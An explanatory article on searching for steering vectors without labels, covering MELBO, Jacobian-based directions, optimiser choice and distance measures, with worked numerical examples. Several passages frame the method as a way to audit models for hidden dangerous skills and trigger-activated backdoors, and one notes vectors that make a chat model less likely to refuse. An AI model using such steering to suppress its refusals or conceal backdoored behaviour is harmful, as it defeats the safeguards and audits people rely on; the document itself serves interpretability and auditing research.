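# Searching for steering vectors that most change a language model's later activations, and controlling their length

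## What is a steering vector, and what does it mean to search for one without labels?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. The model's weights do not change, so removing the vector restores the original behaviour. Researchers make most steering vectors by first choosing a behaviour, such as politeness or refusal, and collecting examples of it. Since 2024, a handful of researchers have instead searched for the vector that most changes the model's later activations, without choosing a behaviour first. They then read the model's output to find out how the vector changes its behaviour.

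### The residual stream

The models are transformers, the design used in almost all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (a small neural network), which processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector.

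*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then the scores into probabilities for the next token.

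For simplicity, Elhage and colleagues leave out the normalisation layer that rescales the stream to a standard size before each block, but this layer matters for steering. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Without the constants, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). A block therefore receives the direction of the stream but not its overall length, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the stream's. A vector of length 5 is large relative to a stream of length 10 but very small relative to one of length 500.

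Now suppose a researcher adds a vector θ at one layer, the source layer. Later layers only ever add to the stream, so θ stays in it all the way up unless some later block happens to subtract it. Meanwhile every later block receives a changed input and produces a changed output. That output goes into the stream as well and alters the input of the next block, and attention blocks spread the disturbance to other token positions. At some later layer, the target layer, the total change is

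change at target = θ + (sum of the changes in the outputs of all blocks in between).

The θ on the right is present whatever its direction. The sum depends on how the blocks respond to θ, and they respond far more to some directions than to others. Searching for effective vectors means looking for the directions that produce a large response.

### A little mathematics

The Euclidean norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the norm of (3, 4) is 5. A search holds its steering vector's norm at a fixed value called the radius, R.

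Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, it is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose an unsteered model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the steered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

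A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input of a function. For example, the gradient of f(x, y) = x² + 3y at the point (1, 2) is (2, 3). Raising x by 0.01 increases f by about 0.02, and raising y by 0.01 increases it by 0.03. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so an algorithm that keeps taking small steps along it will increase the function's value, at least until it reaches the nearest peak.

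If the function has several outputs, the slopes form a table with one row per output, called the Jacobian. For example, the Jacobian of g(x, y) = (3x + y², 0.5y) at zero has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), so a small push along x comes out three times as long and a small push along y comes out half as long. In work on steering, the inputs are the entries of the steering vector and the outputs are the changes at the target layer.

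The toy function also shows where a Jacobian can mislead. The y² term has zero slope at zero, so it does not appear in the table. But a push of length 10 along y gives (100, 5), while the same push along x gives (30, 0). The better direction therefore changes from x to y as the push gets longer. Steering vectors have to be long enough to change what a model writes, so it is not obvious in advance that searching with slopes at zero will find the good ones.

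### From examples, from a target, or from neither

The most common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one set of activations from another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted the second recording from the first. When this vector is multiplied by a coefficient and added to the residual stream while the model processes another prompt, it pushes the text towards warmth. They made a vector for weddings in much the same way. At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding it made the model write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

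Later versions average over many examples, subtracting the mean activation on texts that don't show the behaviour from the mean on texts that do. The standard form is called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, running each question through the model twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) uses one set of prompts to induce a trait and another to suppress it, and a second language model filters out completions that don't fit. In each case, somebody had to supply labels by naming the trait and collecting both sides of the contrast.

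A researcher can also skip the contrast and optimise the vector towards a chosen output. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) test a "supervised steering vector", which is adjusted by gradient steps until the model assigns high probability to a set of example responses. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) train vectors by reinforcement learning, using a reward instead of example responses, and report that the vectors account for much of what full fine-tuning gains on reasoning. Both methods still need a person to define success, through either the example responses or the reward.

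Unsupervised search also does without a target. It looks for the vector of a fixed length R that, when added at the source layer, most changes the activations at the target layer. The algorithm first runs the model normally on a prompt and records the activations at the target layer. It then draws a random vector, scales it to length R, adds it at the source layer and runs the model again. The gap between the two runs at the target layer is the downstream difference. The algorithm computes the gradient of this difference with respect to the vector, takes a step that increases the difference, rescales the vector to length R and repeats. Without the rescaling, it could increase the difference just by making the vector longer. The search usually settles on a local peak, and another random start may lead to a different one. This is useful because researchers hope that different peaks will bring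 out different behaviours.

"Unsupervised" here means only that no one specifies what the model should do differently. A person still chooses the prompt, the two layers and R, and a person or another model still has to look at the results and decide which are interesting. Some other methods called unsupervised require more input. For example, contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that represents truth, needs no labels but does need carefully paired statements.

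Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compared the approaches on Qwen3-14B across seven sets of test questions about risky AI behaviour. Surprisingly, the two unsupervised methods steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one set of questions to another. But labels can still be used to choose among the vectors an unsupervised method finds. *Power Steering* (2026), a longer account of the Jacobian method, describes an experiment on the same model in which each unsupervised method produced twelve vectors and CAA produced one. The choice among the twelve was based on how far each moved the model's answers on the evaluation questions, so some of the advantage in that experiment may come from this selection. The unsupervised vectors also often stopped the model from giving a clear answer at large scales, which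 the CAA vector never did. If the aim is to control a behaviour one can already name, somebody still needs labels to choose among the candidates that unsupervised search finds.

### Why search for nothing in particular?

The main reason to search without labels is to find behaviours that nobody can name yet. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* calls ordinary searches "confirmatory" because researchers find an honesty vector by looking for honesty. This is a serious limit for someone auditing a model before its release. If the model fails a test for some dangerous skill, it may lack the skill, or the auditor may not have found the prompt that brings it out, and the test alone can't show which. Backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, are harder still. Mack and Turner (April 2024) point out in *Mechanistically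 Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that most defences assume the defender already knows what the bad behaviour is.

Their post introduced the method. Andrew Mack wrote it under the mentorship of Alex Turner, who had been first author of the "Love" minus "Hate" paper a year before. The problem is called MELBO, after the post's title, and the name is now also used for their search method. "Mechanistically" means by changing the model's internals rather than by a clever prompt. Mack and Turner prefer this partly because an auditor can apply the same vector to many other prompts, to check whether it brings out a consistent behaviour or only produced one strange string of words. A vector may also bring out behaviours that begin with words the model would almost never choose by itself. A library of such vectors might one day help people monitor deployed models. If a model's activations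 started to resemble a vector from the library, someone could check what that vector does. Mack and Turner present these as possible advantages, not guaranteed ones, and they did not test the monitoring idea.

They also suggest that a quick unsupervised search on a few prompts could show which behaviours a vector can steer before anyone labels data. This is often unclear beforehand, and good contrastive datasets take time and money to build.

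The original 2024 experiments used models of 1.8 and 14 billion parameters, which were small even then. In December 2024 Mack published a successor, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, which used models of up to 32 billion. The original method measured only how far the target activations moved, while the successor also models where they move to. It fits a network with one hidden layer, the deep causal transcoder (DCT), to the whole map from perturbations at the source layer to changes at the target layer. The network's input directions then serve as steering vectors.

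Ayyub and Strand used a simpler method, which picks the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. Finding them takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. In the toy function above, slopes at zero picked the wrong direction for a large push, but on Qwen3-14B the Jacobian's directions did nearly as well as MELBO's full search. The two methods were close when Ayyub and Strand compared the model's scores for the possible answers, and MELBO had a modest lead when they judged the text that the model wrote.

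### The contrast with sparse autoencoders

By 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were already a popular way for interpretability researchers to find directions in a model without labels. An SAE is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a much larger set of units, under a penalty that keeps all but a few units inactive on any given token. Each unit has a direction in the residual stream, which researchers can add to the stream as a steering vector. They usually have a language model write a short description of what activates the unit.

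An SAE learns from what is active in its training data, and it needs a great deal of data. *Deep Causal Transcoding* points out that if a direction is never active in the dataset, representing it adds a penalty to the SAE's loss without improving reconstruction. An SAE could therefore miss a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the data. MELBO instead selects directions by the size of their effect when added to the model's activations, so it can find directions that were never active before, and it may need only one prompt.

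Mack and Turner raise a good objection to their own argument. Even on ordinary text, a model may represent whether its input looks ordinary. If so, some of the machinery for unusual inputs is always weakly active, and an SAE could pick it up. They find this plausible but not certain, and leave it for experiment. They see the search as a complement to SAEs rather than a replacement. In their view, an SAE provides a large catalogue of the features that matter across ordinary text, while the search closely examines a few high-stakes prompts.

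SAEs have performed poorly as a source of steering vectors. Wu and colleagues tested them on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts per task from the SAEs' own lists of labels, and found that plain difference-in-means steered better. Prompting beat every other method. This is only weak evidence about MELBO, though, because the benchmark starts from an existing list of concepts and doesn't measure whether a method can find concepts missing from it.

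## How does the search for a single vector work?

Mack and Turner wrote their 2024 search as one optimisation problem. Number the prompts i, and number the token positions within each prompt t. Let Zᵢₜ(θ) stand for the target-layer activations at position t of prompt i in a run steered by θ, and Zᵢₜ(0) for the same activations in the unsteered run. The search looks for the vector θ that will

maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

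In the formula, the double bars denote the distance between the steered and unsteered activations at one token. The search raises each distance to the power p, adds the results over the tokens of a prompt, raises that sum to the power 1/q, and then adds over prompts. Suppose a vector moves the activations at the three tokens of a single prompt by 1, 2 and 2. With p = 2, the inner sum is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the objective is 9 if q = 1 and 3 if q = 2.

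The search compares activations on tokens already in the prompt, and the formula has no term for the text the model later writes. The researcher generates that text only after the search ends. Any new behaviour is a side effect of the large change in activations.

### What p and q do

The exponent p controls how the change spreads over the tokens. For example, on a prompt of four tokens, one vector might move the activations by 3 at every token, and another by 5 at one token and by 1 at each of the other three. With p = 2, the sum of the changes raised to the power p is larger for the first vector (36 against 28). With p = 4, it is larger for the second (628 against 324), and the token that moved by 5 contributes 625 of the 628. As p grows without limit, only the token with the largest change matters.

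Mack and Turner recommend p = 2 as a default. They use p = 4 when they want the change to be concentrated on a few tokens. They found vectors from values above 4 less interesting because these tended either to do nothing noticeable or to produce gibberish.

With only one prompt, the exponent q doesn't change which vector scores highest, because raising positive numbers to the power 1/q preserves their order. With several prompts, it can. Take p = 2, and suppose one vector moves the activations by a total distance of 10 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while another moves them by 6.5 on both. The first vector scores higher with q = 1, by 101 to 84.5, but the second scores higher with q = 2, by 13 to 11.

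For a single prompt, q changes the steepness of the objective, which matters most at the start of a run. A random vector is usually a poor steering vector because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it lies almost at right angles to any given direction. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and a given direction is typically around 1/√2048, or 0.02. A random vector of length 7 therefore extends only about 0.15 along that direction. If the later layers respond strongly to a limited number of directions, they will barely respond to this vector. The vector itself also contributes to the change at the target layer, but this contribution has length R whichever way the vector points, so it gives the search almost no slope to follow.

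Mack and Turner's experiments are consistent with this. Random vectors of the same length as the good learned vectors usually either left the model's answer unchanged or only led the model to rephrase it. They hypothesize that deep networks are stable against noise, so most disturbances fade as they pass through the layers, but they did not test this extensively.

A large p makes the gradient at the start even smaller. Suppose the activations at one token have moved by only 0.1. With p = 4 and q = 1, the objective is the fourth power of that distance, and its slope is 4 × 0.1³ = 0.004. With q = 4, the objective is the distance itself, and its slope is 1. Mack and Turner therefore sometimes set q equal to p to increase the gradient at the start. The problem disappears if R is large enough for the distances to exceed 1, because the fourth power is steep there, with a slope of 4,000 at a distance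 of 10.

Mack and Turner call their defaults a subjective impression of what works:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Source layer | Where θ enters | Layer 8 |
| Target layer | Where the search measures the change | Number of layers minus 8 |
| R | Length of θ | Between 0.1 and 10 |
| p | Concentration of the change on few tokens | 2 or 4 |
| q | Steepness, and balance between prompts | 1 or p |
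| Token positions | Which tokens enter the sum | All, or only the last few |

"The last few" usually means the marker that opens the assistant's turn at the end of a chat prompt. The range for R spans a factor of 100, so it gives values to try rather than a default.

### One training run

The run described below uses the settings from *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024): the model is Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, the source is layer 8, the target is layer 16, and R = 7.

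1. The algorithm runs the unsteered model on the prompt and stores the activations at layer 16. It needs to do this only once, because neither the prompt nor the model's weights will change.
2. It draws 2,048 random numbers and rescales them into a vector θ of length 7.
3. It runs the model on the same prompt again, adding θ to the residual stream at layer 8, and records the new activations at layer 16.
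4. It computes the objective from the two sets of activations. It then works backwards from layer 16 to layer 9 with the chain rule, which gives the slope of the objective for each of the 2,048 entries of θ.
5. An optimiser uses these slopes to move θ a little way in a direction that increases the objective.
6. The algorithm rescales θ to length 7 and goes back to step 3.

The run stops when the objective no longer rises. It is a small training job because it adjusts only the vector's 2,048 numbers, not the model's 1.8 billion weights.

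This gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find the best vector. It ends at a stationary point, where turning θ slightly in any direction on the sphere of radius R doesn't change the objective to first order. This is usually a local peak, and there may be a higher one elsewhere on the sphere. The peak a run reaches depends on its random starting point.

### Why AMSGrad?

Step 5 doesn't specify how far to move each entry. The simplest rule moves θ by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Momentum uses a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. Adam, the usual choice for training neural networks, uses momentum and also divides each entry's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. This lets an entry whose gradient is always small still move at a reasonable speed.

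Mack and Turner found that gradient ascent with momentum converged, but with very noisy training curves. Adam could oscillate without settling when R was large. They chose AMSGrad, which is Adam with essentially one line changed. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) explains that AMSGrad divides the step by the square root of the largest average of squared gradients seen so far, whereas Adam uses the current average.

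Suppose the gradient for one entry is about 1 during the climb and falls to 0.01 near the peak. Once Adam's average has caught up, Adam divides 0.01 by 0.01, so its steps stay as long as before and can carry θ back and forth across the peak. AMSGrad still divides by 1, so its step is a hundred times shorter and θ can settle. This probably explains the oscillation, though Mack and Turner report only the training curves and didn't investigate the cause. Adam's division also largely compensates for a gradient that is uniformly tiny, as does AMSGrad's early in a run, which may be why setting q equal to p helps only sometimes.

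*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) observes that Adam remains more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better theoretical guarantees. For any fixed setting of Adam's two averaging rates, the paper also constructs a problem on the interval from −1 to 1 in which Adam's average shortfall against the best fixed answer never shrinks to zero, so Adam's failures aren't due only to careless tuning. But AMSGrad's original guarantees apply to convex problems, which have no local optima worse than the best solution, and the steering objective has many. The case for using AMSGrad in this setting therefore rests on Mack and Turner's own runs.

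### A toy example with two peaks

A two-variable example shows why both the radius and the starting point matter. Suppose the steering vector is (a, b) and the downstream change it causes is (a², 0.5b). Increasing a from zero has almost no effect at first and then a rapidly growing one, while the effect of increasing b is always proportional to b.

At radius 0.4, the vector (0.4, 0) causes a change of length 0.16 and the vector (0, 0.4) causes a change of length 0.20, so b is the better direction. At radius 1, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so a is better. The two directions tie at R = 0.5, where R² = 0.5R.

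The search can still miss the better direction. With a single token, p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is a⁴ + 0.25b². On the circle of radius R, b² equals R² − a², so the objective becomes

a⁴ − 0.25a² + 0.25R².

This is lowest where a² = 0.125, or a ≈ ±0.35, and it rises on either side, so both axes are local peaks at radius 1. A run that starts with |a| above 0.35 climbs to the a axis, and one that starts with |a| below 0.35 climbs to the b axis.

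Two runs at radius 1 use plain gradient ascent with a step of 0.1 times the gradient. The objective's gradient is (4a³, 0.5b). The first run starts at (0.6, 0.8), where the downstream change has length 0.54 and the gradient is (0.86, 0.40). The step leads to (0.69, 0.84), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.63, 0.77). The downstream change now has length 0.56. After enough repetitions, the run reaches (1, 0), where the downstream change has length 1.

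The second run starts at (0.2, 0.98), where the gradient is (0.03, 0.49). The first step again increases both entries, but b grows faster in proportion to its size, so rescaling reduces a from 0.200 to 0.194. The run ends at (0, 1), where the change has length 0.5, half the length reached in the first run. No small turn of the vector would increase this length, so the algorithm cannot detect that a better peak exists.

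Since the dividing line sits at a ≈ ±0.35 whatever the radius, one can also work out how often a random start leads to each peak:

| Radius | Length of change along a | Length of change along b | Random starts that end on the a axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 89% |

Below a radius of about 0.35, the a axis isn't a peak, and every run ends at b. At radius 2, the a direction is four times as effective as b, but about one run in nine still ends at b. Anyone who wants only the strongest vector therefore needs to run the search several times, though finding the weaker peak too is useful for seeing a range of behaviours. In a real model, nobody knows how many peaks there are or what share of the starts leads to each one.

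### Larger steps

Instead of taking small steps, the algorithm that *Deep Causal Transcoding* recommends in effect takes an infinitely large step each time. It replaces the current vector with the gradient, rescaled to the right length. In the toy example at radius 1, a vector that starts at (0.50, 0.87) moves to (0.76, 0.65), then to (0.98, 0.19), and then to within about 0.02 of the peak at (1, 0). Mack reports that on language models the algorithm typically converges in about ten iterations if it trains enough vectors at the same time.

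### Could slopes at zero replace the search?

*Power Steering* takes its vectors from the Jacobian, J, instead of climbing the objective. For a very short vector θ, the downstream change is close to Jθ, so with p = 2 and q = 1 the objective is close to ‖Jθ‖². In the toy example, J has rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), so this method picks b at every radius, which is wrong for radii above 0.5.

Mack tried something very close to this in 2024. In reply to a reader's question about the original post, Mack described computing the second derivatives of the objective, with p = 2 and q = 1, for one prompt on Qwen-1.8B. The first few directions in which the objective curved most did nothing interesting at any length, and Mack felt that the full search was needed. The matrix of second derivatives of ‖Jθ‖² is 2JᵀJ, and its top eigenvectors are the directions that the Jacobian J stretches most. So for the same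 prompt and layers, Mack's directions are mathematically the same as those of *Power Steering*.

In 2026 those directions did work on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so Mack's conclusion was too strong. It isn't clear why the first attempt failed. The useful directions may often be further down the list. For the comparison on Qwen3-14B, *Power Steering* used the vector numbered 9 in a set of twelve, which someone checking only the first few would have missed. The 2024 attempt also covered only one prompt on an older model, which may matter too.

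On Qwen3-14B, the vectors from the full search and from the Jacobian also resembled each other far more than random vectors in 5,120 dimensions would. So at least in that model, much of what the full search finds already has a slope at zero. But the resemblance was only partial, so the full search may also find some directions like a.

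## How should the downstream difference be measured?

So far, the search has measured the downstream difference by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the steered and unsteered activations. A reader of Mack and Turner's 2024 post suggested two alternatives. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two activations, so it measures only the change in direction. KL divergence compares the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities rather than their activations. The choice affects which vectors the search finds, and each measure can give a high score to a vector that does nothing interesting.

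### What each measure rewards

Suppose the unsteered activation at the target layer is (10, 0). One steering vector changes it by (2, 0) and another changes it by (0, 1). The first change is twice as large in Euclidean distance. But the first vector produces (12, 0), which points the same way as (10, 0), so its cosine distance from the unsteered activation is 0. The second vector produces (10, 1), whose cosine distance is 1 − 10/√101, or about 0.005, so the second change is larger by that measure.

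The first vector has very little effect, because the next normalisation layer turns (10, 0) and (12, 0) into the same input. Later blocks do add outputs of the same size to a longer stream, so they change its direction slightly less. Still, a search that maximises Euclidean distance may return a vector that mostly lengthens the stream.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which is about detecting harmful prompts, also argues for comparing angles, because Euclidean distance mixes up which concept is present with how intense it is, and because the stream grows longer with depth. The second reason matters little here, since a search compares all its candidate vectors at the same target layer. Cosine distance still partly reflects intensity, because the stream carries many concepts at once and strengthening one usually changes the stream's direction.

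Cosine distance can still count a change in direction that no later layer uses. Suppose the target layer is the last one, and the model chooses only between "yes" and "no", with equal scores before steering. RMSNorm rescales (10, 1) to about (1.41, 0.14). If the score for "yes" is twice the second entry and the score for "no" is always 0, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.57 and the KL divergence is about 0.01. If neither score depends on the activation, the KL divergence is 0, but the cosine distance is 0.005 in both cases.

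A steering vector can increase KL divergence without acting through the intervening layers. The vector stays in the residual stream up to the last layer, so if it points along the output direction of some rare token, it can raise that token's score directly. A model steered this way may just repeat the token. Trivial rewording can also produce a large KL divergence. If a model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and steering swaps these probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76 nats, even if the rest of the answer stays the same.

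The order of the two distributions matters too. Suppose a model begins its answer in some unusual way 0.1% of the time without steering and 50% of the time with it. The divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is about 2.8, while the divergence of the unsteered from the steered is about 0.7. The first order gives a higher score for making an unlikely output likely, so it seems better for finding hidden behaviours.

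None of the three measures accounts for whether the steered text makes sense, so a vector that produces gibberish can score well on all of them. Preventing this depends mostly on the choice of radius.

### The three measures at small radius

For a short steering vector v, the downstream change is close to Jv, as in *Power Steering*, so the squared Euclidean distance is close to

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv.

The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and turns a column of numbers into a row.

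For cosine distance, let z be the unsteered activation, and split Jv into a part along z and a part at right angles to it, (Jv)⊥. The part along z changes only the length. The other part turns the activation by an angle of about ‖(Jv)⊥‖/‖z‖. One minus the cosine of a small angle is about half the angle squared, so

cosine distance ≈ ‖(Jv)⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²).

In the example with (0, 1), this gives 1/200, or 0.005, as before.

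For KL divergence, J has to be the Jacobian of the model's output scores instead of the target-layer activations. The formula is

KL ≈ ½ vᵀJᵀFJv.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probabilities respond to small changes in the scores. A token with probability p has the entry p(1 − p) on the diagonal of F, and two different tokens with probabilities p and q share the entry −pq. In the "yes" and "no" example, steering raised the score of a token with probability 0.5 by 0.28, so the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.28², or about 0.01. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent formula in terms of the last layer's activations. KL divergence has no linear term because it is 0 without steering and is never negative.

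All three expressions have the form vᵀMv for some fixed matrix M. Among vectors of a given length, this is largest along the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction that M stretches most without turning it. The best direction therefore doesn't depend on R, as long as R is small enough for the approximation to hold. If the search sums a measure over several tokens or prompts, the same argument applies to the sum of their matrices.

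The search can't start at v = 0, because the gradient of vᵀMv is 2Mv, which is zero there. The vectors v and −v also score equally, although at working lengths they may have quite different effects on the model.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the KL formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula is accurate for small steps. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000.

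The small-radius formula for KL can be badly wrong for useful steering vectors, which are often not small steps. Suppose a vector raises the score of a token by 8, and the token had a probability of 0.001. Its probability rises to about 0.75, and the divergence of the unsteered distribution from the steered one is about 1.4, but the formula predicts 0.03. For a token that starts at 0.5, the formula overestimates the divergence, predicting 8 when the true value is 3.3. A search that uses the formula will therefore favour outputs that are already likely, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find behaviours that the model almost never shows.

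The KL matrix also responds to few directions. On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that its eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they estimated that its effective number of directions is below about eight (0.2% of 4,096), though they calculated this from an approximation that kept only 50 directions. This is partly because the model usually assigns substantial probability to only a few next tokens. A KL search at one token position of one prompt may therefore find few steering vectors.

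### Does the answer depend on the coordinates?

Some researchers prefer KL divergence for a more theoretical reason. If we rewrote a model so that one entry of its residual stream was always twice as large, and adjusted the later layers to compensate, the model's outputs would stay the same. The KL divergence for the corresponding steering vector would also stay the same, but Euclidean and cosine distances could change. Picozzi concludes that distances between activations have no special standing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) similarly points out that a change of coordinates preserves a small perturbation's effect on a token's score, but generally not the angles between directions computed from averaged Jacobians.

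This objection seems weaker for a real transformer than for a network in the abstract. RMSNorm divides the residual stream by a multiple of its Euclidean length, so most changes of coordinates would require a different normalisation step. Rotations are an exception because they preserve length, but they also preserve Euclidean and cosine distances.

Switching to KL wouldn't fully remove the dependence on coordinates, because the search still has to hold the steering vector at length R, which depends on the coordinates at the source layer. Picozzi found a similar dependence when computing steering directions with a penalty on step size. The directions agreed almost perfectly across coordinate systems when the penalty changed along with the coordinates, but differed substantially when the penalty always used ordinary Euclidean length.

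### Outlier dimensions

A few entries of the residual stream can be far larger than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all small by current standards. In XLNet's last layer, one entry averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they removed this one entry, the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

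Activation size varies a lot among newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. A measure that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another.

The large entry's effect on a steering search depends on whether the steering vector changes that entry. If the entry stays the same, it cancels out of the Euclidean distance, but it makes cosine distance almost insensitive to changes in the other entries. For example, adding a change of length 100 at right angles to an activation with one entry of 8,000 gives a cosine distance of about 0.00008, while the same change to an activation of length 100 gives 0.29. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), which studies image models, proves that the cosine similarity of two vectors approaches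 1 as the entry they share grows.

If the vector does change the large entry, Euclidean distance is the measure that becomes unreliable. Reducing 8,000 by a tenth adds 640,000 to the squared distance, whereas changing 2,000 other entries by 1 each adds only 2,000. The search could then end up optimizing only the change in that one large entry.

This is a problem because the large entries often don't control the model's behaviour. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the changes in predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Measuring the KL divergence between predictions therefore avoids much of the problem. To correct cosine similarity, they standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and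 dividing by its standard deviation. In a search that uses Euclidean distance, only the division would matter, because the mean cancels out when one activation is subtracted from the other.

Euclidean searches may avoid most of this problem. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that very large activations first appear in the first layer's MLP block in Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models, and that the residual stream carries most of them onwards. A steering vector added at layer 8 comes after that point, so many of the large entries should cancel when the unsteered activations are subtracted from the steered ones, unless later blocks change them. Nobody seems to have checked this for the vectors that MELBO finds.

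### Which tokens should count?

The largest entries tend to occur at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes these "massive activations", which occur at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are large at most tokens. In two Llama 2 models, massive activations and outlier features had no dimensions in common.

Outlier activations often occur at the first token of the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to remove this outlier by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger, so it may persist in future architectures too. Leaving the first token out of the sum is a simple precaution, and a search that measures only the last few tokens already does this.

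Measuring only the last few tokens also changes how similar two vectors' effects appear. Mack compared two of the original vectors, which were at right angles but both made Qwen-14B-Chat less likely to refuse. Over all the prompt's tokens, the changes they caused at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the similarity was 0.87. This is only one pair of vectors, but it suggests that activations at the end of the prompt are more closely related to how the model will answer, while the earlier tokens add differences that matter less to the answer.

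Measuring KL divergence only at the last token of the prompt could miss much of a vector's effect. The prediction there is only for the first token of the answer, and a vector could leave that token unchanged but alter everything after it. In 2024, after finding hundreds of vectors with similar effects, Goldman-Wetzler plotted the KL divergence at the last token for each. The plot seemed to show where in the series the vectors for writing code stopped working, but it didn't show this for vectors that made the model write science problems or speak like an alien. Goldman-Wetzler suspected that one token was too small a sample, but wasn't sure.

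In principle, the next-token distribution contains much more information than the likely next word. Picozzi cites earlier work that reconstructed much of a prompt from this distribution alone. But some of that information may lie in small differences between unlikely tokens, and KL divergence gives those little weight. It might be better to have the unsteered model write a full answer, run the steered and unsteered models over it, and add up the divergence at every token. This would catch changes that appear later in the answer, but each step of the search would take longer.

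### Averaging over prompts, or measuring each one separately

The original method measures the change on each prompt separately and then adds the results. With p = 2 and q = 1, the sum equals the squared length of one long vector made by joining the changes from all the prompts. *Deep Causal Transcoding* instead averages the changes over tokens and prompts before measuring their size, so opposite changes cancel.

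Take three steering vectors and two prompts of one token each:

| Changes on the two prompts | Average squared length, each prompt measured separately | Squared length of the average change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 16 | 8 |
| (5, 0) and (−5, 0) | 25 | 0 |

The two methods rank the vectors in opposite orders. The gap between the two columns is the variance of the change across prompts. Measuring each prompt separately counts this variance as much as a consistent effect, and averaging first leaves it out.

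*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related kind of averaging. The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, averages the Jacobian between a middle layer and the last layer over many texts and token positions. The paper shows that the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction is the product of three numbers: the average size of the effect, its consistency across later tokens, and its consistency across texts. Both consistencies range from 0 to 1. The table has only one token per prompt, so only the size and the consistency across prompts matter. The second vector has an average effect of 4 and a consistency of 0.71, which gives 2.83, the square root of 8.

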